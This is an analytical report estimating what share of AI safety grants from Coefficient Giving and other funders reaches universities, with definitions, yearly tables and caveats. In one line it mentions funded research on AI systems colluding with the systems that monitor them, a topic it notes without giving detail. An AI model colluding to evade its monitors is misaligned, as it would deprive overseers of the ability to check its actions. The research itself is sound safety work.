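The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that buys services and hires staff for university research groups. In July 2017 Coefficient Giving gave it $403,890 to support its work with CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The grant went to an outside charity because universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. BERI had already helped CHAI with its website and events, and the grant let it also hire people such as research engineers and software developers. Some of the money was for BERI's own core staff.

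Berkeley itself would have received little or none of this as cash. But the main purpose was to help a university research centre, which would otherwise have had to pay for the same services from its own budget or do without them. The middle definition therefore includes BERI's grants for university groups, although counting them in full slightly overstates the benefit to the universities.

Most of the other BERI grants of this kind are small. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*, an entry on a website that copies funders' grant data, lists $40,000 over three years for a project under Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University. Good Ventures lists another $40,000 for a collaboration with the AI researcher David Krueger. BERI also received $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and $30,000 for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's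 research group at MIT. In October 2023 it received $70,000 to expand a programme that, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*, offers researchers services that are hard to get through their universities. All five grants are below the unofficial list's $190,000 cut-off, so they don't affect the yearly count. Including them would add only $215,000.

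Some laboratories receive money both through their university and through BERI. Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at Berkeley, for example, got $775,000 through the university and $59,400 through BERI, so the narrow definition excludes only 7% of that money. For CHAI's smaller purchases, the two routes may well have been interchangeable, which is another reason to count them together.

BERI has also received money that had little to do with helping a university. In April 2022 Coefficient Giving gave it $1,008,127 for SERI MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. There is some case for counting this grant, because the "SERI" in the name refers to a Stanford initiative, but participants did not need to be at Stanford or any other university. None of the three definitions includes it. Counting everything BERI receives would be a mistake, because it would include this grant, which is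 more than twice the size of BERI's 2017 grant for CHAI.

#### The National Science Foundation

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made a much larger pass-through grant of $5 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF), covering a quarter of the $20 million budget for NSF's programme on safe learning systems. According to Open Philanthropy, the programme was to regrant the money for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that use machine learning. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) capped awards at $800,000 over three years, or $1.5 million over four years for projects that included experiments on a real system.

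Museums, research laboratories and other nonprofits could apply as well as universities. In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, all at universities except for one partner, which was a university's research institute. The projects involved 15 institutions, including Wisconsin, Princeton, Harvard, Pennsylvania and Berkeley. NSF's announcement gives only the combined amount. If Coefficient Giving paid a quarter of it, about $2.7 million of its money reached universities in this round. The second round had the same eligibility rules, so the rest of the $5 million probably went to similar places.

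Coefficient Giving's $5 million grant to a government agency counts because the money is philanthropic, even though the agency distributes it. The other $15 million is not philanthropy, so it is excluded, as government grants are elsewhere. Some of the projects are rather far from what most AI safety funders support, such as one about power grids and another about testing the software of self-driving cars. They are included because Coefficient Giving counts the grant as work on the risks of advanced AI, and this report follows its label here as elsewhere.

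The money may also have bought somewhat less research than a direct grant would have. NSF set no special limit on overhead for this programme, so universities could charge their usual rates, which are often much higher than Coefficient Giving's 10% cap.

#### FAR.AI

The pass-through grant that is hardest to classify is also the largest. In 2024 Coefficient Giving gave FAR.AI $12 million to distribute to other researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says that the programme is for academics and independent researchers, and that for now it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record. It names four grantees, all at universities: Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, Wenbo Guo at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich. FAR.AI does not say how much each received.

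FAR.AI's tax return for 2024 shows that it paid out $1.46 million in grants that year, all to recipients in Europe. FAR.AI offers its returns for download on *We are committed to transparency*, and Siviq, a website that republishes data on nonprofits, has the 2024 figures. ETH Zurich is the only European university among the four, so it may have received most or all of the money. That is a guess, because the spending table gives only the region and *Grantmaking* may not name every grantee.

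The $1.46 million is 12% of the $12 million. Most of the rest was probably still in FAR.AI's accounts at the end of 2024, since its donor-restricted funds rose from $1.4 million to $14.8 million that year. Those funds include gifts from other donors, so they don't show exactly how much of the grant was left. The three American researchers presumably received their money later, if FAR.AI paid them directly.

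There are two reasonable ways to count this grant. A cautious count includes only the money that demonstrably reached a university, which for 2024 is at most $1.46 million. The middle definition includes all $12 million, to be consistent with award-year counting. This is a generous assumption, since some of the money may go to independent researchers or to FAR.AI's own costs. The $12 million also equals 14% of the $86 million on the unofficial list for 2024, so any result for that year should be given both with and without it. FAR.AI's other grants are not pass-through grants. For example, Coefficient Giving's $2.4 million for "AI Alignment Research Projects" in 2024 does not appear to be for regranting, so it doesn't count as university money.

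### Fellowships and grants to individuals

In April 2022 Good Ventures recorded $1,840,000 for that year's class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students in AI. The database lists the fellowship itself as the organisation and doesn't mention a university. But the students were doing research at universities, often in the same laboratories that received grants directly, and their departments might otherwise have had to pay for them.

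Fellowships count in the middle definition, as support for university research, but not in the narrow one, because the funder chooses a person rather than a university. A department cannot use the money to hire a different student or buy equipment. Measuring concentration also requires dividing each fellowship class among universities, which is hard to do without looking up every student. Leaving fellowships out matters because the 2022 class alone cost more than all of the narrow university grants in 2019.

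Grants to professors raise a similar problem. Open Philanthropy lists $680,000 for research on AI benchmarks by Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and names Kang as the organisation. It also lists $615,000 to the university for research on how to audit AI systems without revealing secret information about them. A search for universities alone would find less than half of this money. By contrast, Coefficient Giving supported Lionel Levine's research on AI alignment by paying $342,645 to his university, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research*.

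The type of research doesn't predict which route the funder will choose. A direct grant may suit a professor who wants to avoid university overhead or may soon change jobs, but it can also pay for work outside the university, such as consulting. The middle definition includes Kang's grant because it was for research and he is a professor. Coefficient Giving has withheld the names of most individual recipients since 2023, and the middle definition cannot include grants to unnamed professors, so the middle figures for recent years may be too low.

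Bundled grants are harder to classify. In April 2022 Good Ventures listed $16,306,737 for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems and left the organisation column blank. Some of the money may have gone to universities, but the row does not show how much. Counting all of it as university money would add more than any other decision here apart from CSET, and counting none of it could be almost as wrong. The bundle should stay in the overall total, but only the parts traceable to a university should count as university money. If some recipients remain unknown, the university share for 2022 will be a minimum.

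### Student groups, courses and other headings

Open Philanthropy's grant to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub doesn't count as university money under any definition, even though the hub is in Cambridge and many of the people who benefit are students at the university. The hub is a separate network of students and professionals that runs events, fellowships and retreats, and its main purpose is to recruit and train people, not to support the university's research. Open Philanthropy lists the grant as £298,384, or approximately $589,903. That is nearly two dollars to the pound, far above the exchange rate at the time, so one of the figures is probably out of date. The funder updated the amount in May 2025.

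Whether a grant for a course counts in the narrow definition depends on who received it. Coefficient Giving paid the University of Illinois $58,141 so that the philosopher Ben Levinstein could develop a course. That grant counts as narrow, as does a $100,000 grant to Berkeley for a course in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Coefficient Giving also paid Michael Specter $62,000 to update and teach two courses on existential risk at MIT. This grant has much the same purpose as the Illinois one, but it counts only in the middle definition because it went to an individual. A definition based on purpose would avoid this inconsistency, but someone would have to decide how much of the work under every grant was really academic, and two people could easily reach different answers. The sums here are too small to justify that.

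The funder's headings cause a more serious problem. Coefficient Giving listed an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin, titled "AI Safety Research", under "Global Catastrophic Risks". It listed another AI safety grant to the same university, for work that draws on computational complexity theory, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Filtering the database by the second heading misses the $885,000 grant, which belongs in the narrow count because its title makes its purpose clear.

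Looking beyond the AI heading also brings in grants that would lower the university share, such as the one to the Cambridge hub. A search of the other headings therefore has to cover every recipient, not only universities. If that isn't possible, it is safer to count only the grants under the AI heading and report the known omissions separately.

### What the definitions do to 2019

For 2019, the three definitions give these results (arithmetic, rounded, from the unofficial copy of Coefficient Giving's list as read up to early October 2026, grants above about $190,000 only):

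| Definition | University money | All AI safety grants counted | University share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $1.3 million | $8 million | 16% |
| Middle | $4.6 million | $8 million | 58% |
| Wide | $60 million | $63 million | 95% |

The middle definition includes about $3.3 million in fellowships and pass-through grants that the narrow one excludes, roughly two and a half times what universities received directly. The wide definition adds only one more grant.

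The narrow and middle definitions exclude CSET from both the university money and the total. Keeping its $55 million in the total would reduce the narrow share to 2% and the middle share to 7%. Those would be correct shares of everything Coefficient Giving awarded for AI safety that year, but they would make universities look unimportant because of a very large grant that a university received. It makes more sense to exclude CSET from both figures and describe the result as a share of all other grants.

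Counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded also raises the wide share. If the CSET grant were spread evenly over its five years and the others were left unchanged, 2019 would include $11 million of it, and the wide share would be 82%. That is still far above the middle share, so the grant's timing explains only part of the gap.

The middle definition best measures how much donors spend on university research, provided that large pass-through grants such as FAR.AI's appear separately. The narrow definition needs fewer assumptions and is better for comparing universities. The middle and wide definitions give the same result in years without a CSET award.

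## The university share of Coefficient Giving's grants, year by year

From 2016 to 2025, universities directly received about 23% of the AI safety money on Coefficient Giving's list, or $102 million of $434 million. Both totals exclude CSET, the Georgetown policy centre. The yearly share ranges from 7% to 89%, mostly because one or two very large grants can determine the share for a given year.

These sums and the yearly figures behind them are calculated from an unofficial copy of the funder's AI grant list, read up to early October 2026 and limited to grants above about $190,000. The copy seems nearly complete through 2024 but lacks most of 2025, so the 2025 share is very uncertain.

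### How the count works

The method is to take the list, mark each recipient as a university or not, add up the amounts by award year, and divide the university money by the total. Ten consecutive entries from July to October 2024, in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, show how this works in practice:

| Recipient | Amount | University money? |
|---|---|---|
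| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Narrow |
| Princeton University | $863,143 | Narrow |
| University of California, Berkeley | $739,866 | Narrow |
| University of Oxford | $622,167 | Narrow |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Middle |
| BERI, for a research group at MIT | $30,000 | Middle |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank | $5,119,246 | No |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | No |
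| Talos Network | $662,378 | No |
| Ali Merali, an individual | $54,650 | No, because the entry names no university |

Under the narrow definition, universities received $3.9 million of $11.1 million, or 36%. The middle definition also counts the two pass-through grants, which raises the share to 41%. Removing the two grants below the $190,000 cut-off leaves the narrow share at 36%.

Omitting a large grant distorts the share far more. The unofficial copy lacks the $5.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and without it the narrow share of these entries would be 67%. The omission matters much less for 2024 as a whole because the year's total is so much larger. Adding the grant back lowers the 2024 share by about one percentage point.

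The copy also lacks some AI safety grants under other headings. One is the $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin, which Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* dates to December 2024.

The copy's total roughly matches the funder's own figure. In spring 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* put the programme at more than 320 grants and more than $450 million. The copy's total to the end of 2024, including CSET, is $426 million. Adding two items it lacks, the think tank's $5.1 million and a $16.6 million pooled grant from 2022, brings it to $448 million. Small grants and awards from early 2025 could easily account for the rest. The comparison is rough because the funder rounds its figure and may not update it often, but the copy is unlikely to be missing many tens of millions of dollars in grants from before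 2025.

### The yearly table

The narrow columns exclude CSET from both the university money and the total, while the wide share includes it in both.

| Award year | University grants, narrow | All AI safety grants | Narrow share | Wide share, known grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $5.8 million | $6.5 million | 89% | 89% |
| 2017 | $9.0 million | $43 million | 21% | 22% |
| 2018 | $1.5 million | $3.7 million | 41% | 41% |
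| 2019 | $1.3 million | $8.3 million | 16% | 95% |
| 2020 | $1.1 million | $15 million | 7% | 7% |
| 2021 | $20 million | $35 million | 57% | 82% |
| 2022 | $14 million | $57 million | 25% | About 40% |
| 2023 | $5 million | $70 million | 7% | 7% |
| 2024 | $20 million | $86 million | 23% | 38% |
| 2025 (partial) | $24 million | $109 million | 22% of listed grants | Unknown |
| 2026 | No count | Over $1 billion (forecast) | Unknown | Unknown |

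The wide column is less reliable than the narrow one. For most years it adds only CSET and the larger fellowship, pass-through and professors' grants described earlier, so it probably misses some fellowship classes and is more likely too low than too high. It also leaves out the $5 million for the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, which made its first awards in 2023. If Coefficient Giving's grant also dates from 2023 and is part of the $70 million, the wide share for that year would be 14% instead of 7%.

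The wide share for 2024 depends mostly on FAR.AI's $12 million for regranting. If none of that money counts as university money, the wide share drops from 38% to 24%, almost the same as the narrow share.

### The grants behind the jumps

The 89% university share in 2016 comes almost entirely from one grant to launch CHAI, which Open Philanthropy lists at $5,555,550. It made up 96% of what universities received and 85% of all grant money that year. The other grants came to less than $1 million, and universities got roughly a quarter of that.

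In 2017 grants to universities rose by more than half, to $9.0 million, but their share fell to 21% because a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, made up 70% of the year's total. Without that grant, the university share would have been 69%.

From 2018 to 2020 universities received $3.9 million in all, less than CHAI alone got in 2016 and 14% of the three-year total of $27 million. Their share fell from 41% to 7%, mainly because total grants quadrupled. University money fell much less, from $1.5 million to $1.3 million and then $1.1 million. The percentages for these years mean little because the sums are so small. One more university grant of $1 million would have raised the 2018 share from 41% to 53%, but the 2024 share by less than a point.

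In 2021, the university share reached 57%, largely because of CHAI's renewal of about $12 million, which was 60% of that year's university money. Excluding the renewal from both the university total and the overall total still leaves a share of 35%. The other university grants came to about $8 million, roughly seven times the university total for 2020.

The 2022 figure depends almost entirely on one award to MIT, which accounts for about $13 million of the $14 million. The rest includes $562,128 for Northeastern University to study the inner workings of large language models and $239,061 for a policy fellowship at Georgetown. Good Ventures lists both grants in the last two months of the year. Without the MIT grant, the narrow share for 2022 would be 2%.

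University money then fell to $5 million in 2023, while the total rose by 23%. The share dropped mainly because no university got an award on the scale of MIT's or CHAI's. The growing total had little effect, since universities would have received only 9% even if the total had stayed at its 2022 level.

University money rose to $20 million in 2024, apparently through many medium-sized grants. The four university grants in the example above range from about $0.6 million to $1.7 million and together make up a fifth of the year's university money. Removing any one of them would change the 2024 university share by less than two points, so that share is a better guide to the funder's general practice than the shares for 2016, 2021 or 2022.

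### The pooled grant of April 2022

The 2022 figures also omit the bundle of alignment grants that Coefficient Giving made in April of that year, because the unofficial copy lacks it. That bundle is larger than all the narrow university grants for 2022 combined.

The database row lists no recipients, but Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24. Of these, 23 worked at universities, counting one at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small graduate institute. The other, Peter Clark, worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The page doesn't show how the $16,604,737 was divided among them.

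The list of names is also incomplete. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, with a total of $14,459,002, lists four people without an institution. The later version removes them and adds four professors. The four who were removed probably kept their grants, since the total went up and the funder has stopped naming most individual recipients.

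That makes 28 known recipients, 23 of them academics. If all 28 received the same amount, about $593,000, the academics received $13.6 million in total. Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for up to $1 million over up to two years. Even if Clark and the four individuals each received the maximum, the academics would have received $11.6 million, assuming there were no other unnamed recipients and no one received more than $1 million.

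This money counts under the middle and wide definitions, because both include grants to professors. It counts under the narrow definition only if the funder paid the universities rather than the professors personally, and we can't tell which because the organisation field is blank. Later in 2022 the funder paid Northeastern University to continue supporting David Bau, one of the 23, so it may well have paid universities in April too.

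If the pooled grant counts in the total but not as university money, the narrow share for 2022 falls from 25% to 19%. If all of it went to universities, the share rises to 42%, or $31 million of $74 million. If universities received $13.6 million of it, the equal-split estimate, the share would be about 38%. The 25% in the yearly table results from a gap in the copy, so a range of 19% to 42% better reflects what is known.

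### Spreading the grants over their terms

Counting each grant in the year it was awarded puts all of CHAI's five-year renewal in 2021 and all of MIT's grant in 2022. This makes the amount universities have to spend appear to change more from year to year than it does.

One is to spread only the three largest university grants and leave everything else in its award year. CHAI's renewal then adds $2.4 million a year from 2021 to 2025, on the assumption that it began in January 2021. The last part of its 2016 grant adds $1.1 million to 2020 and $0.7 million to 2021. The term of the MIT grant isn't known, so the calculation assumes three years, or $4.3 million a year from 2022. For 2021 this gives:

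- university money: $20 million − $12.0 million + $2.4 million + $0.7 million = $11.1 million;
- all grants: $35 million − $12.0 million + $2.4 million + $0.7 million = $26.1 million;
- share: $11.1 million ÷ $26.1 million = 43%.

The same steps give a university share of 15% for 2022, or $7.7 million of $50.7 million. The share would instead be 19% if the MIT grant ran for two years and 12% if it ran for five.

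This version treats universities differently from other organisations, even though grants to those organisations also often run for several years. The alternative is to spread every grant evenly over the award year and the next two. Three years is a reasonable guess because the Texas and Northeastern grants were for two years and a large 2025 grant to FAR.AI was for three. The share for 2021 is then the university money awarded from 2019 to 2021 divided by all the money awarded in those years.

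| Year | Award-year share | Three largest university grants spread | Every grant spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| 2021 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 2022 | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 2023 | 7% | 15% | 24% |

These are all narrow shares, which exclude CSET and the pooled grant. About half of the jump in 2021 comes from counting each grant in full in the year it was awarded. The share rises by 50 percentage points with that method, by 29 if the three large grants are spread over time, and by 24 if all grants are spread.

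The size of the 2022 drop depends more on the method. It is 32 percentage points if grants are counted in the year they were awarded, 28 if only the large grants are spread over several years, and 5 if every grant is spread over three years. The last figure is probably closest to what happened to research budgets, because there is no good reason to assume that only universities received their money over several years. That method still understates how long CHAI's money lasted, because it spreads a five-year grant over three years.

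Spreading grants over several years also changes the 2023 figure. The funder awarded universities only $5 million that year, but with the CHAI and MIT instalments they would have had $11.7 million to spend, more than in 2022. University groups may not have noticed a shortage of money, although the funder was making few new commitments to them. Spreading has little effect on the cumulative share, because it moves money between years and only the part that falls after 2025 is left out of the total.

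### The missing grants of 2025

For 2025, the copy contains $109 million in grants, of which $24 million (22%) went to universities. The $109 million is less than a third of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for the year, and *AI safety funder bulletin* counted $400 million in public grants. The gap is therefore largely due to grants missing from the copy.

The largest grant in the $109 million is $28,675,000 to FAR.AI over three years from September 2025 (Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*). Without it, the university share of the listed grants would be 30% rather than 22%.

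Some of the missing grants can be found elsewhere. Four went to universities:

- $1,922,145 to Stanford for AI benchmarks, in Good Ventures' entries for June 2025;
- more than $800,000 to researchers at Ohio State, for work that includes how AI systems might collude with the systems monitoring them, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, which gives no award date;
- $615,000 to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which Open Philanthropy lists among its grants from around the start of 2025;
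- $412,500 over two years to a team from Waterloo and Carleton, two Canadian universities, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

The four missing university grants total about $3.7 million if all of them belong to 2025. Five missing grants to other organisations total $18.5 million. Good Ventures lists two to FAR.AI in April 2025, for $6,650,000 and $2,420,253. Open Philanthropy lists $4,132,488 for Epoch AI, $2,995,207 for GovAI and $2,320,000 for Global Shield, which campaigns for policies against global catastrophes. Universities received about 17% of the missing money that can be traced, and adding all nine grants to the 2025 figures lowers the university share only from 22% to 21%.

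Nine grants are a small and uneven sample, though. The Ohio State and Waterloo awards are known because the universities publicised them, and grants to other universities may have gone unpublicised. However, the largest missing grants are probably training grants listed under other headings, which rarely go to universities.

Including these training grants lowers the university share from 32% to 18% across thirty of the AI safety grants that Good Ventures' database lists for April to June 2025. The thirty grants total $80.1 million and come from the database's June entries, its April and May entries and an earlier copy, with duplicates removed. Twenty-three are under the AI heading, and universities received $14.1 million of their $44.3 million, or 32%. The other seven are under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks" and fund courses, fellowships and field-building. They total $35.8 million,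 and the only one to a university was $244,728 to Chicago.

The 18% is the better guide to the funder's $351 million, because that total includes fieldbuilding. But it can't be used as an estimate for the whole year, because it covers only part of one quarter and BlueDot Impact's $25.6 million is nearly a third of the money. The database also generally leaves out grants funded by other donors.

A reasonable estimate of the university share for 2025 is therefore a range, from 7% to 22%. The low end applies if universities received only the $27.7 million that can be identified, which is 8% of $351 million or 7% of $400 million. The high end applies if the missing grants went to universities as often as the listed ones. The share could be higher if the copy lacks an unusual number of university grants, but the training grants make that unlikely. The 18% from the spring sample suggests that the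 true figure is not at the very bottom of the range.

The difference between the lower end of this range and the 23% for 2024 doesn't show that universities' share fell, because the 2024 figure uses the total from the grant list. The listed university grants for 2024 are 12% of the funder's own total of $168 million, but even that figure isn't fairly comparable with 2025, because the list is far more complete for 2024.

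### Why 2026 has no figure yet

There is no usable count of university grants for 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion that year. The three largest awards mentioned earlier total about $298 million and are to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, none of which is a university.

To keep a 23% share of $1 billion, universities would need $230 million in one year, more than twice the total of their direct grants on the list from 2016 to 2025. That is possible, but it would take either several awards much larger than any in the table or many more grants of the usual size. Their share seems more likely to fall, and it could do so even if university grants doubled or tripled. Tripling the roughly $20 million from 2024 would give $60 million, or 6% of $1 billion.

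### The share over the whole period

The cumulative 23% is weighted by money, so it mostly reflects the later years. The years 2022 to 2025 account for 74% of all the money on the list, and the 89% share in 2016 has very little influence. A simple average of the ten yearly shares would be 31%, because it gives the $6.5 million of 2016 as much weight as the $109 million listed for 2025. The median yearly share is about 22%, close to the cumulative figure, so the result does not depend only on a few large years.

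Whether to count CSET's three awards affects the university share more than any other decision about what to include. Adding their $101.9 million to both the university total and the overall total raises the cumulative share from 23% to 38%.

The missing grants could move the narrow figure in either direction:

| Change to the 2016 to 2025 count | University money | All grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
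| None | $102 million | $434 million | 23% |
| Add the identified missing grants of 2024 and 2025 | $106 million | $462 million | 23% |
| Add the 2022 pooled grant, all to universities | $118 million | $450 million | 26% |
| Raise the 2025 total to $351 million, with no further university grants | $105 million | $676 million | 16% |
| Raise the 2025 total to $351 million, with 22% to universities | $155 million | $676 million | 23% |

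Grants below $190,000 add little uncertainty because they make up at most about 6% of the money. Even if half the money in these grants went to universities, the cumulative university share would rise by less than two percentage points.

Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from 2025, so the share through 2024 is more certain. Universities received $78 million of the $325 million in grants listed through that year, or 24%. The largest known gap in those years is the pooled grant. The share would be 23% if none of that grant went to universities and 28% if all of it did. Including 2025 widens the range to 16% to 26%. If the funder meets its forecast for 2026, it will commit more that year than in the previous ten years combined, even counting the full $351 million for 2025. The cumulative share will then depend mainly on how much of the 2026 money goes to universities.

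## The university share at the other funders

Outside Coefficient Giving, the university share depends mostly on the funder. Less than 1% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went directly to universities. In a 2024 round that the Fund also organised, the Future of Life Institute gave universities 96% of the money it contributed. Across all funders combined, the university share in 2024, the best-documented recent year, was between 11% and 36%.

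Unless a funder states a total itself, the sums in this section are arithmetic from grant lists read up to early October 2026.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the easiest of the smaller funds to count. Its published grant list gives both the project and the charity that receives the money, so it is usually clear whether a university is the legal recipient.

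According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the 2025 round came to $34.33 million for 89 organisations. Three of these are university groups: a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell ($170,000), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ($311,000) and a language-processing group at Toronto and Michigan ($101,000). Together they got $582,000, or 1.7% of the round. The Oxford money goes to a development trust fund rather than the university, so it counts only under the middle definition, like the earlier grant to Cambridge in America. That leaves $271,000, or 0.8%, under the narrow definition.

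The middle definition also includes two grants paid through BERI: $141,000 for a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. These raise the total to $1.44 million, or 4%. The China lab accounts for half of that, and the main reason to treat it as a university group is its name. If it is an independent organisation, the middle share is 2%.

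These percentages are of the whole round, which includes biosecurity and other causes. If only the 86% that went to AI is counted, the university share is 1% under the narrow definition and 5% under the middle one. The round also includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, which recipients collect only if other donors contribute too. Excluding all the pledges would raise the share of the whole round under the middle definition only from 4% to 5%.

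The fund has three sets of 2024 grants to count: the main round, gifts that Jaan Tallinn made through its "Initiative Committee", and a smaller round for research on AI hardware. The table also includes the 2026 round.

| Grants | All grants | Universities, narrow | Universities, middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, main round | $19.9 million | $1.5 million (8%) | $2.0 million (10%) |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $16.6 million | $0.4 million (2%) | $4.4 million (26%) |
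| 2024, hardware round | $4.1 million | $1.0 million (25%) | $1.0 million (25%) |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | $0.3 million (1%) | $1.4 million (4%) |
| 2026 | $63 million | $1.1 million (2%) | $3.0 million (5%) |

Over the three years, universities directly received about 3% of the fund's money, or about 9% under the middle definition. Both shares are far below the 23% that Coefficient Giving gave to universities under the narrow definition from 2016 to 2025. The comparison is not exact, because the fund's totals include some causes other than AI, but excluding those could not raise either share to 23%.

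The Initiative Committee's middle share is high because of one gift, $4 million to Mila for its Safe AI for Humanity project. This is the largest grant to an academic institute on the fund's list for these years. The committee's only direct university grant is $400,000 for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford. McAleese's estimate for 2024 used only the main round, so it left out all $16.6 million of the committee's gifts.

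#### Which evaluators choose universities

The Fairness Track, one group of evaluators, recommended almost all the university money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2024 round. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) divides the recommendations among a Main Track, a Freedom Track, a Fairness Track and an average of all the evaluators' views. The round recommended $1.23 million for universities and a university foundation. The Fairness Track contributed $1.13 million of this, which was half of all the money it recommended. The Main Track recommended $11.78 million in total, with only $4,000 of it for a university.

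The difference was smaller in 2025, when university groups got 19% of the Fairness Track's money and 0.3% of the Main Track's. The fund does not publish rejected applications, so these shares don't prove that the Main Track evaluators think little of university research. Applicants in 2025 could also ask for the Fairness Track to consider them, and university groups may have done so more often.

The fund's list describes most of these grants only as "general support" of a laboratory or professor, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is for AI safety and how much is for AI ethics. This section includes them because they come from the same round as the fund's safety grants. Excluding the Fairness Track's share would cut the narrow total for the main 2024 round from $1.5 million to about $0.5 million.

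The size of one university grant depends on whether one counts recommendations or payments. The evaluators recommended $32,000 for a group at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and moral theory. But the fund had already promised the group $480,000 as a "speculation grant", an advance it makes before a round ends. The table uses the $480,000. Counting only recommendations would lower the narrow share of that round from 8% to 6%.

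#### The hardware round

The hardware round funded work on mechanisms in AI chips that could let countries or companies check whether others are complying with an AI agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists three donors: Tallinn with $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute with $1 million and Blake Borgeson with $0.4 million.

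The University of Southern California received $512,000, Oregon State received $271,000, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst received a combined $233,000. The Future of Life Institute gave $956,000 of this total, Borgeson gave the other $60,000, and Tallinn gave universities nothing.

All of Tallinn's money in this round went to companies, and all of the institute's went to universities and nonprofits. The donors may well have divided the grants by legal form rather than by their views of universities, since a charity generally finds it simpler to pay another charity than a company. The 25% university share for the whole round is therefore more informative than either donor's share.

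#### The 2026 round

The 2026 round is nearly twice as large as the one before, mainly because Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and gave about $29 million. Universities received only seven direct grants, totaling $1.05 million, of which $460,000 is for a laboratory at Cornell and $312,000 is for two projects at Berkeley. One of the Berkeley projects concerns AI in health care, so the amount for safety research may be even smaller.

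Only $53,000 of Moskovitz's money went directly to universities, but about $1.6 million went through BERI to the Oxford China Policy Lab and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. His $29 million in this round may also appear in Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants, so adding the two together could count it twice. The round also has about $9 million in matching pledges.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

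The Long-Term Future Fund's grants average about $43,000, so nearly all of them would fall below the $190,000 cut-off used for Coefficient Giving.

The best available evidence on universities is a small selection. ARM Fund's *Grants*, the page of a newer AI fund that the same team launched in December 2023, shows 12 of the Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety grants with the grantee's affiliation. They total $1.35 million. Three name a university:

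- $200,000 to start up computing resources for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge;
- $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, whose affiliation is Oregon State;
- $55,000 for computing for Akbir Khan at University College London.

These three grants come to $475,000, or 35% of the total, but an affiliation is weak evidence that a university received anything. Turner's grant was a stipend, which he could have spent without the university handling any of it. Only Krueger's grant, 15% of the total, clearly paid for a university research group, and even there the entry doesn't show whether Cambridge was the legal recipient.

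The 12 grants are also unlikely to be typical. They average $112,000, more than twice the fund's usual grant, and the team presumably chose them to show donors what it supports. Applying the 35% to the whole fund therefore probably overstates the share going to people at universities. At that rate, they would have received $1.4 million of the roughly $4 million the fund gave to AI safety in 2024.

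The fund's own payout reports could provide a better count, but they appear late and irregularly. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' report, *July 2021*, lists $982,469 for 18 grantees and was, in their words, "substantially delayed". It also records $675,000 that the fund had received from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This money could be counted twice in a combined total, as could Coefficient Giving's donations to the fund.

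### Funders that mainly support academics

Schmidt Sciences probably gives universities a larger share of its AI safety money than any other funder of its size. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced $10 million for 27 projects in February 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences describes the programme as a way to make more use of academic expertise, and the researchers include Yoshua Bengio at Mila, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) also reports two projects at the University of Illinois.

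That identifies five of the 27 projects, four of them at universities under the narrow definition. If each received the average amount, those four would have received about $1.5 million in total. This is a minimum, and the true figure is probably much closer to $10 million, although a safety programme for academics can include other recipients. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says it supports both academic and nonprofit researchers. It lists the titles of the 27 projects but not the researchers or amounts, so a share can't be calculated from it.

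The same page lists 20 later projects on inference-time compute, the extra processing a model does while it works out an answer. Their titles cover subjects such as whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. The page gives no amounts for these either.

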